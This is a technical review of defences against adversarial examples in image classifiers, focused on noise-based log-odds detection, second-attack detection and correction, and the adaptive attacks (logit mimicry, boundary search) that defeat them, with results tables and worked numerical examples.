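Noise rarely changed the class, but it did so much more often than the bound for a flat boundary allows. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the bound on CIFAR-10 limits the chance of a change to about one in ten million per copy. With 2,000 copies per image, at most about one image in 5,000 should have had any copy change class, but 40% did.

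For both pictures, the attack was longer than the distance to the boundary given by Ford and colleagues' formula. The cat's noisy copies were about 19.4 away from the original, which corresponds to noise of size 0.35. With an error rate of 4.15%, the formula puts the boundary 0.61 away, but the attack had a length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, the formula gives 0.20 and the attack had a length of 0.39. The attack followed only one direction per image, so it may have missed a closer part of the boundary. A boundary that bends around the image would also produce more errors than a flat one.

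### Whether noise can restore an attacked image

Sutton and colleagues conclude from their theorems that adding random noise to an attacked image is "very unlikely to produce something which would be correctly classified". Their experiments don't test this directly because they added noise to clean images. The flat-boundary bound applies to an attacked image, with t as its distance past the boundary, but whether it gives a small probability depends on the noise, the attack and the shape of the boundary.

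The astronomically small numbers come from keeping the total length of the noise fixed. On CIFAR-10, a ball with twice the radius of the attack corresponds to a noise size of only 0.036t per pixel value. If the noise size per pixel value, s, is fixed instead, the radius of the ball grows with √D and the bound approaches ½ exp(−t²/2s²), which doesn't depend on the dimension. For t = 0.37, this bound is 0.05%, 30% and 47% at noise sizes of 0.1, 0.37 and 1. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed maximum change per value behaves differently, because its total length grows with the dimension.

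The bound is also weak for images just past the boundary, because it is close to one half when t is close to zero. In the paper's own experiments, the attack stopped at the first successful length, with steps of about 0.02, so its images were on average no more than about 0.01 past the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the attack has a length of 1, noise of the same length would return about 29% of noisy copies to the true class, and noise ten times as long would return about 48%.

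Sutton and colleagues prove a related exception for clean data. They consider a ball whose two halves each contain one class, with no gap between them. When the dimension D is high, nearly all points in the ball lie close to the boundary between the halves, at a typical distance of about 1/√D of the radius. Noise with the same radius as the ball shifts a point across the boundary by a similar amount, so about a quarter of noisy points change class however high the dimension. When they separate the halves by a fixed gap, the probability that a noisy point changes class falls exponentially with the dimension.

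The cone that Roth and colleagues measured around adversarial examples is consistent with the claim that noise rarely restores the class. The average probability of the true class can rise even if noise raises and lowers its log-odds equally often. Suppose the log-odds are −3, a probability of 4.7%, and noise moves them to −5 in half of the noisy copies and to −1 in the other half. The average probability rises to about 14%, although the wrong class remains more probable in every copy. This effect, a curved boundary or both could explain the measured cone.

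The results of Hosseini and colleagues and of Dziedzic and Krishnan, in which the true class ranks first after noise is added, are harder to reconcile with a flat boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan measured about 85% accuracy on noisy copies of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but flat boundaries would have limited accuracy to 50%. Even if noise restored half the copies of each image near a flat boundary and all copies of the other images, at least 70% of the images would have to be in narrow or curved regions for accuracy to reach 85%.

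## The log-odds test that detects attacks and recovers the original class

Adding noise to an attacked image can shift the log-odds enough to reveal the attack, even if the wrong class still ranks first. Roth and colleagues built a test on this effect. They argue that plain random noise strong enough to restore the true class usually reduces accuracy too much, so they use weaker evidence by measuring which class gains on the predicted one when noise is added. This lets them both detect an attacked image and identify its likely original class.

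### How the test works

Let y be the class that the network predicts for an input x, and z any other class. The log-odds of z against y are f_z(x) − f_y(x), where f_z is the logit of class z. They are negative at the start, because y has the highest logit. The test has six steps:

1. Record the log-odds of every other class against y.
2. Add random noise η to many copies of the input and compute the same log-odds for each copy.
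3. For each class z, average the change over the copies.
4. Subtract μ and divide by σ, the mean and standard deviation of this change for clean training images of class y.
5. Subtract a threshold τ. If the result is zero or more for any class, flag the input.
6. Give a flagged input the class with the largest result. An unflagged input keeps the class y.

Each pair of classes has its own μ, σ and τ. As a formula, the standardised shift in step 4 is

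(E[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)] − μ) / σ,

where E is the average over the noise.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat so that the network labels it "dog", and the only other class is "deer". In this invented example, the logits are 12 for dog, 4 for cat and 3 for deer, and with noise they average 7, 5 and 5.5.

| Measured against "dog" | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without noise | −8 | −9 |
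| Average log-odds with noise | −2 | −1.5 |
| Shift | 6 | 7.5 |
| Usual shift for clean dog pictures (μ ± σ) | 1 ± 1 | 4.5 ± 2 |
| Standardised shift | 5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold τ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Excess over threshold | 2.5 | −1 |

The test flags the picture as adversarial and returns "cat" as the original class. The deer logit rose more than the cat logit in absolute terms and is higher after noise, but on this network noise also raises the deer logit for clean dog pictures. Dog still has the highest average logit, so noise alone would not have corrected the prediction.

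Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise (which takes only two values) at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies of the input for each combination of noise type and strength. They ran the test separately for each combination and took the majority result. The running time grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies. Using only the best combination and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster, without a large drop in performance.

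Computing the means and standard deviations requires only clean images. The thresholds were chosen on a held-out set of clean and attacked images to detect as many attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. The paper describes the detection test as independent of the attack, but this calibration uses examples of an attack.

An optional second-level classifier can replace the simple rule in step 6. For each predicted class, Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression that predicts a corrected class from all the standardised shifts. It helps most when several classes are far above their thresholds. They trained it on PGD images and argued that it would be hard to attack, because its few inputs are random and the classifier is simple.

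### Why noise should reverse an attack

The argument for the test starts from the last layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features φ(x), so the log-odds of z against y equal

(w_z − w_y) · φ(x),

where w_z and w_y are the two classes' lists of weights. Only movement of the features along the direction w_z − w_y changes this number. An attacker who could set the features directly would push them straight along the weight difference between the wrong class and the true class, since any sideways movement would be wasted.

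Real attackers can change only pixels, but gradient attacks come close to this ideal. When the network is confident in the true class, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is almost exactly that weight difference. Backpropagation then converts it into pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations moved the features much further than random noise of about the same length did, and much more in the direction of the weight difference.

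Adding noise η to an attacked image x + δ produces the same image as adding the perturbation δ to a noisy original x + η. The attacker tuned δ to x, so it should work less well on x + η. The features then move back along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which raises the true class's score relative to the wrong one's. A natural image has no such displacement for noise to reverse. Roth and colleagues prove which direction is best in feature space, but their claim that common attacks fit the exact pixels too closely is a conjecture supported by experiments.

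A short calculation shows which property of the network the test measures. For a classifier without hidden layers, the log-odds are a linear function of the pixels, so noise with mean zero raises and lowers them equally and the average shift is zero for every image. For a smooth function h and weak Gaussian noise of size s, the average shift is approximately

(s²/2) × Σᵢ ∂²h/∂xᵢ²,

where h is the log-odds and the sum runs over all pixel values. The test therefore responds to how the log-odds curve around the input. PGD searches for points where the true class's log-odds against the wrong class are as low as possible. Around the bottom of a valley the values rise in every direction, so noise raises the average. The curvature in any one direction can be tiny: with 3,072 pixel values, a shift of 6 requires an average contribution of only about 0.002 from each.

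### Results against ordinary and defence-aware attacks

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Roth and colleagues, where the second-level classifier predicted the corrected classes. The defence-aware attack is the version of PGD that averages the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. For this attack and the two L2 attacks, the thresholds allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%.

| Network and attack | False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected accuracy, clean | Corrected accuracy, attacked |
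|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, PGD | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Wide residual network, defence-aware | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |
| Seven-layer network, PGD | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 89.5% |
| Seven-layer network, L2 PGD | 1.0% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Seven-layer network, L2 Carlini-Wagner | 4.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
| Seven-layer network, defence-aware | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
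| Four-layer network, PGD | 1.4% | 93.8% | 71.0% | 67.6% |
| Four-layer network, defence-aware | 4.1% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 56.5% |

Without the test, the wide residual network classified 96.2% of clean images and 2.6% of PGD images correctly. The correction therefore barely reduced accuracy on clean images and recovered the correct class for most of the attacked ones. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of attacks on five networks, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The paper gives no corrected accuracy for ImageNet.

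Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made little difference to detection or correction. Weaker attacks were harder to detect but fooled the network less often. When Roth and colleagues reduced the attack budget or deleted a random part of the perturbation, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy after correction did not fall much.

They also compared their method with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. An adversarially trained wide residual network reached 87.3% on clean images and 55.2% under PGD, far below the log-odds method's 92.7%. But PGD on an adversarially trained network targets the whole defence, whereas ordinary PGD ignores the log-odds test. The log-odds method's 56.0% under a defence-aware attack is the fairer comparison, and it leaves the method with almost no advantage over adversarial training under attack.

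Even the 56.0% depends on how well the attacker adapted. Roth and colleagues also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging the loss over noisy copies worked better. Two groups later found much stronger attacks.

### Imitating the logits of clean images

Hosseini and colleagues designed their logit mimicry attack to make an image's logits, with and without noise, resemble those of a typical clean image of the wrong class. An ordinary attack instead aims to make the wrong class win by as much as possible.

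The attacker first takes clean images that the network assigns to the target class t and averages their logits. This gives one profile without noise, h, and another with noise, h′. PGD then minimises

0.25 × ‖f(x′) − h‖ + 0.75 × ‖f(x′ + η) − h′‖,

where x′ is the attacked image, f(x′) is its full list of logits, and the bars denote straight-line distance.

In the invented example, suppose clean dog pictures have average logits of 9 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for deer without noise, and 7.5, 2.5 and 4 with noise. If the attacked cat picture has these same logits with and without noise, its log-odds shift by 1 for cat and 4.5 for deer. These are the average shifts for clean dog pictures, so both standardised shifts are zero and the test does not flag the picture.

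Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same network and budget as for their noise curves. Each attack fooled the network on more than 99% of images. The table gives the log-odds test's detection rate at a false positive rate of 5%, with Gaussian noise added to pixel values that range from −1 to 1.

| Noise size | Carlini-Wagner loss | Same loss, averaged over noisy copies | Logit mimicry |
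|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

At the three larger noise sizes, the test detected over 96% of ordinary attacks, even with a false positive rate of 1%. It never detected more than 2.2% of mimicry attacks. An attack that averaged the loss over noisy copies cut detection to 3.6% with noise of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, but at other settings the test still detected most of that attack's images.

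The mimicry images triggered fewer alarms than clean images did, probably because the attack targets the average of the clean profiles, while real clean images scatter around that average and some cross a threshold. A more flexible detector might therefore flag images that are unusually close to the average.

Hosseini and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish clean from attacked images, using the logits without noise and the average logits with noise. When they trained it on ordinary attacks, it outperformed the log-odds test on those attacks, but it caught at most 1.6% of mimicry images at a false positive rate of 5%. A version trained on mimicry images caught 62.7% of them, but the detection rate fell to 1.7% when the attacker added the detector's loss to the attack objective.

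In a last attempt, Hosseini and colleagues trained the detector in 25 rounds, each time on new images made to evade its current version. The final detector caught 83.1% of plain mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to evade it. The researchers conclude that the statistics of logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence, including the failure of repeated retraining, comes from one network trained in the ordinary way.

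### Confidence and stability in one number

The other strong attack came from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, who defeated thirteen published defences, including this one. They began by splitting the average shift for each class z into two terms:

- the average log-odds of z against y with noise, which are high if the prediction is unstable;
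- the lead of y over z without noise, which is high if the network is very confident.

The attacked cat in the example has a lead of 8 without noise and log-odds of −2 with noise, a shift of 6. The average clean dog has a lead of 6 without noise and log-odds of −5 with noise, a shift of 1. The attacked image's extra confidence accounts for 2 of the 5-point difference between these shifts, and its lower stability under noise accounts for the other 3.

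The split explains why the test detects such different attacks. PGD maximises the loss, which makes the network far more confident than it is about ordinary images. A minimum-norm attack stops near the boundary, where confidence is low but noise easily changes the prediction. The defence-aware attack that Roth and colleagues used, PGD averaged over noisy copies, produces a more stable image, but the test could still detect it because it pushes confidence as high as it can.

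The strongest noise that Hosseini and colleagues tested had size 10 and was clipped to a range from −1 to 1. It sends about 92% of pixel values to one extreme or the other, almost regardless of the picture. The noisy copies of all images are then nearly the same to the network and should have similar logits, so differences in the shift must come mainly from the logits without noise. Yet the test still caught 98.6% of the Carlini-Wagner images, which the attack had optimised for a lead of 50. At this setting, the test was probably detecting overconfidence rather than relying on noise to move images back towards their true class.

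Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for images with ordinary confidence and stability. They used PGD to match the attacked image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. They ran this attack against the released code for the wide residual network, with a budget of 8/255. It always fooled the network, and the test caught 17% of the images with one noise source and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%. The correction step could not recover any of these images, because an unflagged image keeps the attacker's class.

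This attack and the defence-aware attack of Roth and colleagues both averaged over noise and had the same budget on the same kind of network. Changing what the attack optimised reduced the detection rate from 71.4% to zero. The shift towards the true class is therefore a by-product of the objectives in common attacks, and an image can be misclassified and lie just as close to its original without this shift.

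The performance of other detectors also depends on the attack. Feature squeezing compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours. Roth and colleagues quote CIFAR-10 figures in which it detected all L2 Carlini-Wagner images but only 55% of PGD images, almost the reverse of the log-odds test's relative strengths. In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) found a pattern in a network's gradients that appears after PGD and its close relatives but not after Carlini-Wagner attacks. The pattern also depends on the attack's loss and distance measure, so they present it as a way to identify the attack method rather than as a general defence.

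### Attackers who cannot see the network

Logit matching requires the network's gradients. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers who can only submit images and read the resulting labels. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit images to the defended network and record the labels.
2. Train a substitute network on those images and labels.
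3. Create more images by shifting the existing ones along the substitute's gradients, and repeat the first two steps.
4. Attack the substitute, and send the resulting images to the defended network.

Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the original training images. They measured the percentage of attacked images that the defence either classified correctly or flagged, minus the percentage that an undefended network classified correctly. For this comparison they used the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier ones.

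Averaged over the different amounts of training data, the log-odds test gained 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST. When the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, the gain was 31.9 points. Only one other defence gained more than 25 points on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points.

Part of the benefit may come from leaving the attacker less data for training the substitute, since the attacker receives no class labels for flagged images and discards them. Mahmood and colleagues note that this helps only if the test is accurate and does not greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. They leave open whether an attacker could do better by also learning from the flagged images. The attacks on the substitute used ordinary objectives, so the gains do not show how well the test would work against an attacker who trained a substitute and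 then matched logits on it.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to propose detectors that rely on unstable predictions. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing body of work that compares predictions across harmless changes to the input. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of the image instead of adding noise and proposes unstable predictions as a sign of attack. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measure how much selected neurons change when the input changes, because they hold that adversarial examples are "always less robust". The mimicry images of Hosseini and colleagues contradict that premise, since they were nearly as stable under noise as clean images.

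The radiology detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska is close to a two-class version of the log-odds test. It adds Gaussian noise eight times, takes the median change in the predicted probability of disease, and flags the image if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation found for clean images. It then treats the class that the prediction moved towards as the original. Across three networks, three kinds of medical image and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of successful attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 3.0%.

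The attacks stopped as soon as the class changed, which tends to leave images near the decision boundary, where a small change in log-odds produces a large change in probability. Deep inside the wrong region, where the probability is close to 100%, the same change in log-odds might barely change the probability. Measuring probabilities instead of log-odds therefore gives attackers an extra way to evade the detector, by making the model highly confident in the wrong class.

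Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an adaptive attack would have to withstand noise and that such attacks are hard to make, but they did not test one. On CIFAR-10, both logit attacks had withstood noise years earlier with perturbations of the usual size. The medical networks have a single output, so an attacker would have to control only one number before and after noise, instead of ten.

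Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested their detector more severely in *A Few Large Shifts*. One of its two scores replaces random noise with a few image transformations, learned from clean images to change the network's intermediate features but keep its predictions stable. The score is high if an input's prediction changes a lot relative to its features. On CIFAR-10, this score alone reached an area under the curve between 97.1% and 99.6% against five standard attacks.

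The other score checks whether small auxiliary networks can reconstruct features in earlier layers from those in the last hidden layer. An adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255 then used PGD to fool the classifier and lower the combined score at the same time. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of the images it had originally classified correctly. A different adaptive attack, used against detectors in earlier work, had left the figure at 33.7%.

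Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the log-odds test would work better on an adversarially trained network, where matching the logits of another class is harder. Results from Yun and colleagues suggest that combining a detector with adversarial training can help, although they used a different detector. With an adversarially trained classifier, their system withstood the same attack on about 93% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They caution that stronger attacks on the detector, including ones with repeated restarts, still need to be tried.

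## Attacking the input a second time to detect or correct it

Natural images usually keep their class under random noise, but a gradient attack can change that class with a tiny perturbation. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues use both properties to recognise unmodified images. The defender attacks every input and treats those that are unusually hard to attack as suspicious.

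### Two requirements for a clean image

The defender takes three measurements:

1. Add Gaussian noise and sum the absolute changes in the class probabilities.
2. Run a targeted attack on the input and count the gradient steps it needs to reach a chosen class.
3. Run an untargeted attack and count the steps it needs to leave the predicted class.

If any of the three numbers exceeds its threshold, the defender rejects the input. On ImageNet, the noise had size 0.1, which barely affects the predictions for clean images. The targeted attack could take up to 200 steps, enough to change the class of most clean images.

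Images from a minimum-norm attack fail the first check because noise easily changes their class. An attacker can avoid this by averaging the loss over noisy copies of the image, but this pushes the image deep into the wrong class's region, so the defender's attack needs more steps to move it out.

Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After about 100 steps of a noise-averaging attack, the attacked images began to look as stable under noise as clean ones. At almost the same point, they started to need more steps than clean images to reach a random class. After 400 steps, the middle ranges of the two groups hardly overlapped.

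They then attacked the whole detector with a four-term loss, in which one term rewards misclassification and another rewards stability under noise. A step count has no gradient, so the other two terms reward images whose class changes after a single step. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and changes of that size are often visible. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%, for PGD at three learning rates (the size of the attacker's steps).

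| Check | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a chosen class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Steps to any other class | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All three combined | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise check, it got worse at passing the targeted one. The combined detector can do worse than its best single check because each check needs a looser threshold to keep the total false positive rate at 20%. Its lowest detection rate was 49% at that false positive rate and 26% at a false positive rate of 10%. Feature squeezing, the earlier method in the comparison, detected at most 0.3% of images from an attack adapted to it.

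The lowest rate on CIFAR-10 was 37%. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise of only 0.01, and clean images lie relatively further from the boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only where both of its assumptions hold. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds per clean image.

### A point that passes both tests

Yu and colleagues concluded that the two requirements conflict for an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues looked directly for images that meet both:

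1. Run 100 steps of PGD to turn the original into a confident adversarial image.
2. Take the point halfway along the line between the two.
3. If this point is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is close enough to the boundary but unstable under noise, move towards the adversarial image.
4. Keep halving the interval until a point passes both checks. If a point fails both, start again with a new adversarial image.

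Within the same budget, this reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

The original evaluation had two problems. Optimising four terms at once is difficult, so the attack may have got stuck. The code also left out the sign operation in PGD. Without it, steps become tiny when the network is confident, because the gradient of the usual loss can shrink to 0.00001 or less. The detector's own attacks also lacked the sign operation, so the number of steps they took depended on the network's confidence as well as on distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign operation.

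A rough calculation suggests that an attacker could easily meet both requirements. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of 0.1 per value allows an L2 distance of up to 39. With noise of size 0.1, an image 0.3 past a flat boundary would keep its wrong class in 99.9% of noisy copies. A single signed step of 0.005 per value has an L2 length of 1.9, which is more than enough to bring the image back across the boundary. Stability under noise requires some distance from the boundary, but far less than the noise-averaging attack produced.

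### Counting the steps of a second attack

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, also attack every input, but they flag those whose class changes too easily. They argue that training moves the decision boundary away from natural images, while most attacks stop soon after crossing it.

The CLEVER score estimates the smallest perturbation that would change an image's class. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 after the fast gradient sign method, 0.033 after the basic iterative method and 0.0005 after a Carlini-Wagner attack. Computing the score took about 19 minutes per image, so the detector instead counts the iterations an ordinary attack takes to change the class. The simplest version flags any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean for clean images, which gives a false positive rate of 10%.

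With the basic iterative method as the second attack, the area under the curve on one CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% for Carlini-Wagner images but only 71.2% for fast-gradient images. That network classified only 80.3% of clean test images correctly, so many clean images were also easy to attack. On ImageNet, the area was between 97% and 98% for all four attacks tested, and the second attack needed about one step for an adversarial image and about four for a clean one.

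*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) describes the same pattern in other detectors of this kind, which catch strong attacks such as Carlini-Wagner much more reliably than weaker ones. A strong attack here is one that finds a very small perturbation.

The noise-stable images of Yu and colleagues needed more attack steps than clean images, so a detector that flags only low step counts would miss them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more robust adversarial images can evade their method, but expect these to need visible changes. They therefore added adversarial training and a second detector for large perturbations, and report that the success rate of their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0%. This result does not show how much the step count contributed. Flagging both very low and very high counts might not help, because an attacker could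 search the line between the original image and a high-confidence adversarial image for a point with an ordinary count.

### Gradient directions before and after noise

*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) uses the direction of a second attack to detect adversarial inputs. For a given class, the method takes one small gradient-sign step from the input and records the direction in which the network's features move. It repeats this after adding one random perturbation to the input, and again for the nearest known clean image of the predicted class. The three directions tend to agree for clean inputs, but for adversarial inputs the direction often changes after the random perturbation and differs from that of the clean neighbour.

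The detector compares the three directions in pairs for each of the four most probable classes, and a random forest (a vote among decision trees) combines the similarities. A gradient that changes direction after a small random change to the input indicates a curved loss surface. The log-odds test also depends on curvature, but it needs many noisy copies to measure an average shift. With only one, this detector reached an area under the curve of 99.6% against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.7% with five. Across five attacks, the average area under the curve was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet.

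Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to fool the classifier and raise all the similarities at once. The detector's area under the curve fell to between 62% and 64%, not far above guessing. Even this may overstate the detector's resistance, because the attack fooled the classifier on only 54% to 60% of images, despite a budget of 0.1. A better-optimised attack might both fool the classifier more often and avoid detection.

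### Taking the label that a second attack produces

If an adversarial image lies just past the boundary of its true class, a second attack should push it back. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack a suspected input until its label changes, then take the new label as the true class. The defender doesn't need to know the original image or the true class, because the second attack only has to lower the network's confidence in the current label.

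In the simplest version, the defender computes the gradient once and moves the image along its sign in small steps. Morimoto and colleagues show that this leads back towards the original if the image is very close to the boundary of its true class, every class other than the true and adversarial ones has a low logit, and the network is roughly linear nearby. The direction doesn't have to be exact, as long as the first boundary the image crosses leads to the true class.

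They tested seven untargeted attacks, using 1,000 images per attack that the network had classified correctly. Two of the attacks work without gradients. Local search changes a few pixels by large amounts and uses only the output probabilities, while HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels. The speech test used recordings of ten spoken commands.

The table compares how often the simplest version and a noise vote recovered the true class. The noise vote adds random noise of a fixed L2 length to 25 copies of the input and takes the majority class. For each attack, the table gives the noise vote's best result across five noise lengths.

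| First attack | CIFAR-10, second attack | CIFAR-10, noise vote | ImageNet, second attack | ImageNet, noise vote | Speech, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.2% | 57.0% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| Basic iterative | 100% | 79.7% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 81.8% | 99.4% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Saliency map | 99.4% | 58.9% | 99.9% | 89.1% | 100% |
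| Local search | 91.1% | 17.0% | 98.1% | 42.1% | not tested |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 71.8% | 99.7% | 82.3% | not tested |

The second attack doesn't necessarily lead back toward the original image. On CIFAR-10, a DeepFool step from a Carlini-Wagner image pointed almost directly at the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean the same direction). For local-search images, the step was nearly perpendicular to the direction of the original, but it still reached the true class in about 91% of cases. These images were far from their originals, at an average L2 distance of 5.8, but close to the decision boundary.

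All these images lay very close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool step that changed the label had an average length between 0.0003 and 0.02, depending on the first attack. Roth and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.37 for PGD images that used the full perturbation budget. The high success rates therefore apply to attacks that stop almost as soon as the class changes.

Saving the image as an ordinary file might undo some of these attacks. Rounding pixel values to 256 brightness levels shifts an image by about 0.0011 in any given direction, and for four of the seven attacks on ImageNet, the average DeepFool step back across the boundary was shorter than that.

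### A directed step compared with random noise

If an adversarial image lies at distance t from a flat boundary, a step in the right direction crosses the boundary once it is slightly longer than t. Random noise of any strength moves fewer than half of the noisy copies back across. Morimoto and colleagues therefore expected the noise vote to do poorly and were surprised when it succeeded on ImageNet. They conclude that the boundary must bend around many adversarial images.

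Noise can restore the correct class even when the boundary curves only very slightly. On ImageNet, noise of length 1 restored 98.8% of adversarial images made with the basic iterative method, whose average distance from the boundary was about 0.0008 by the DeepFool measure. At that distance, by the earlier approximation for curved boundaries, most noisy copies return to the correct class if the radius of curvature is below about 625. A step directed at the boundary covers the same distance, is more than a thousand times shorter than the noise, and also works if the boundary is flat.

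The noise vote also depends on choosing the right noise length. On CIFAR-10, it restored at most 15% of images from any attack when the noise had length 10, because the copies spread into many other classes. When the noise was very short, most copies kept the wrong class. The second attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its length adjusts to each image. Increasing its maximum step size from 0.01 to 10 had almost no effect on the results.

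### Targeted attacks and inputs far from the boundary

A second attack can also lead to the wrong class. Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 5 for "dog", 4.9 for "cat" and 1 for "deer", and the gap between "dog" and each other class closes by 10 per unit of distance. The cat boundary is then 0.01 away and the deer boundary 0.4 away, so the second attack returns "cat". If a more confident first attack produces logits of 12 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 3 for "deer", the cat boundary is 1 away and the deer boundary 0.9 away, so the second attack returns "deer".

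Morimoto and colleagues tested this problem with attacks that targeted the classes the network ranked second to fifth for the original image. The table gives the recovery rates for the second- and fifth-ranked classes.

| Targeted attack | CIFAR-10, second class | CIFAR-10, fifth class | ImageNet, second class | ImageNet, fifth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
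| Basic iterative | 99.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| Saliency map | 99.3% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 85.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

The fast gradient sign method caused the most failures. It moves in a straight line, and on CIFAR-10 it took an average L2 distance of 9.2 to reach the fifth most likely class, compared with 1.1 for the second. In one failed case, a third class lay between the wrong region and the true one. In another, the true class was nearby but the gradient pointed elsewhere. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attacker can choose targets far less likely than the fifth.

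These results contrast with those of Kurakin and colleagues, who found that images attacked toward the least likely class returned to the true class especially often after being photographed. The two methods depend on different properties of the space around an image. Photographing disturbs the perturbation in many directions at once, and recovery requires only that the true class score highest afterwards. A second attack follows one path and stops at the first new class it reaches, which may not be the true class even if that class occupies most of the space around the image.

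### The second attack needs a detector

The correction method treats every input as adversarial, so it changes the label of a correctly classified clean image to a wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues therefore apply it only to inputs that a detector has flagged. Hedge Defense and the counterattacks for CLIP, covered in a later section, do not have this restriction.

They paired it with the detector of Zhao and colleagues, using the basic iterative method for both detection and correction. Averaged over four attacks on ImageNet, the detector detected 99.3% of adversarial images, and the combined system correctly classified 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 94.0% and 88.8%. But accuracy on clean images was only 87.6% on ImageNet and 86.6% on CIFAR-10, because the second attack mislabelled every clean image that the detector flagged by mistake. If one ImageNet input in a thousand were adversarial,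 the system would correct about one attack for every 124 clean images it mislabelled.

The detector and the correction method also share a weakness, because both rely on adversarial images lying close to the boundary. An attack that pushes an image deeper into the wrong region could evade the detector, and then the correction step would never run. Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attack designed against the combined system.

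### Covering part of the image

A defender can also disturb an image in a structured way, without computing gradients. The detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* slides a dark square across the image and classifies it at each position. It then averages the entropy of the class probabilities over all n positions:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ ),

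where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The default rule flags an image if H exceeds 0.1. This is a strict limit, since a prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another already has an entropy of 0.08.

The score measures average uncertainty while part of the image is hidden. The paper presents it as a measure of how much the predictions fluctuate, but the formula doesn't compare predictions across positions. An image classified with certainty as "cat" at half the positions and as "dog" at the others would score zero. An image that gets 70% for cat and 30% for dog at every position would score 0.88, although its prediction never changes.

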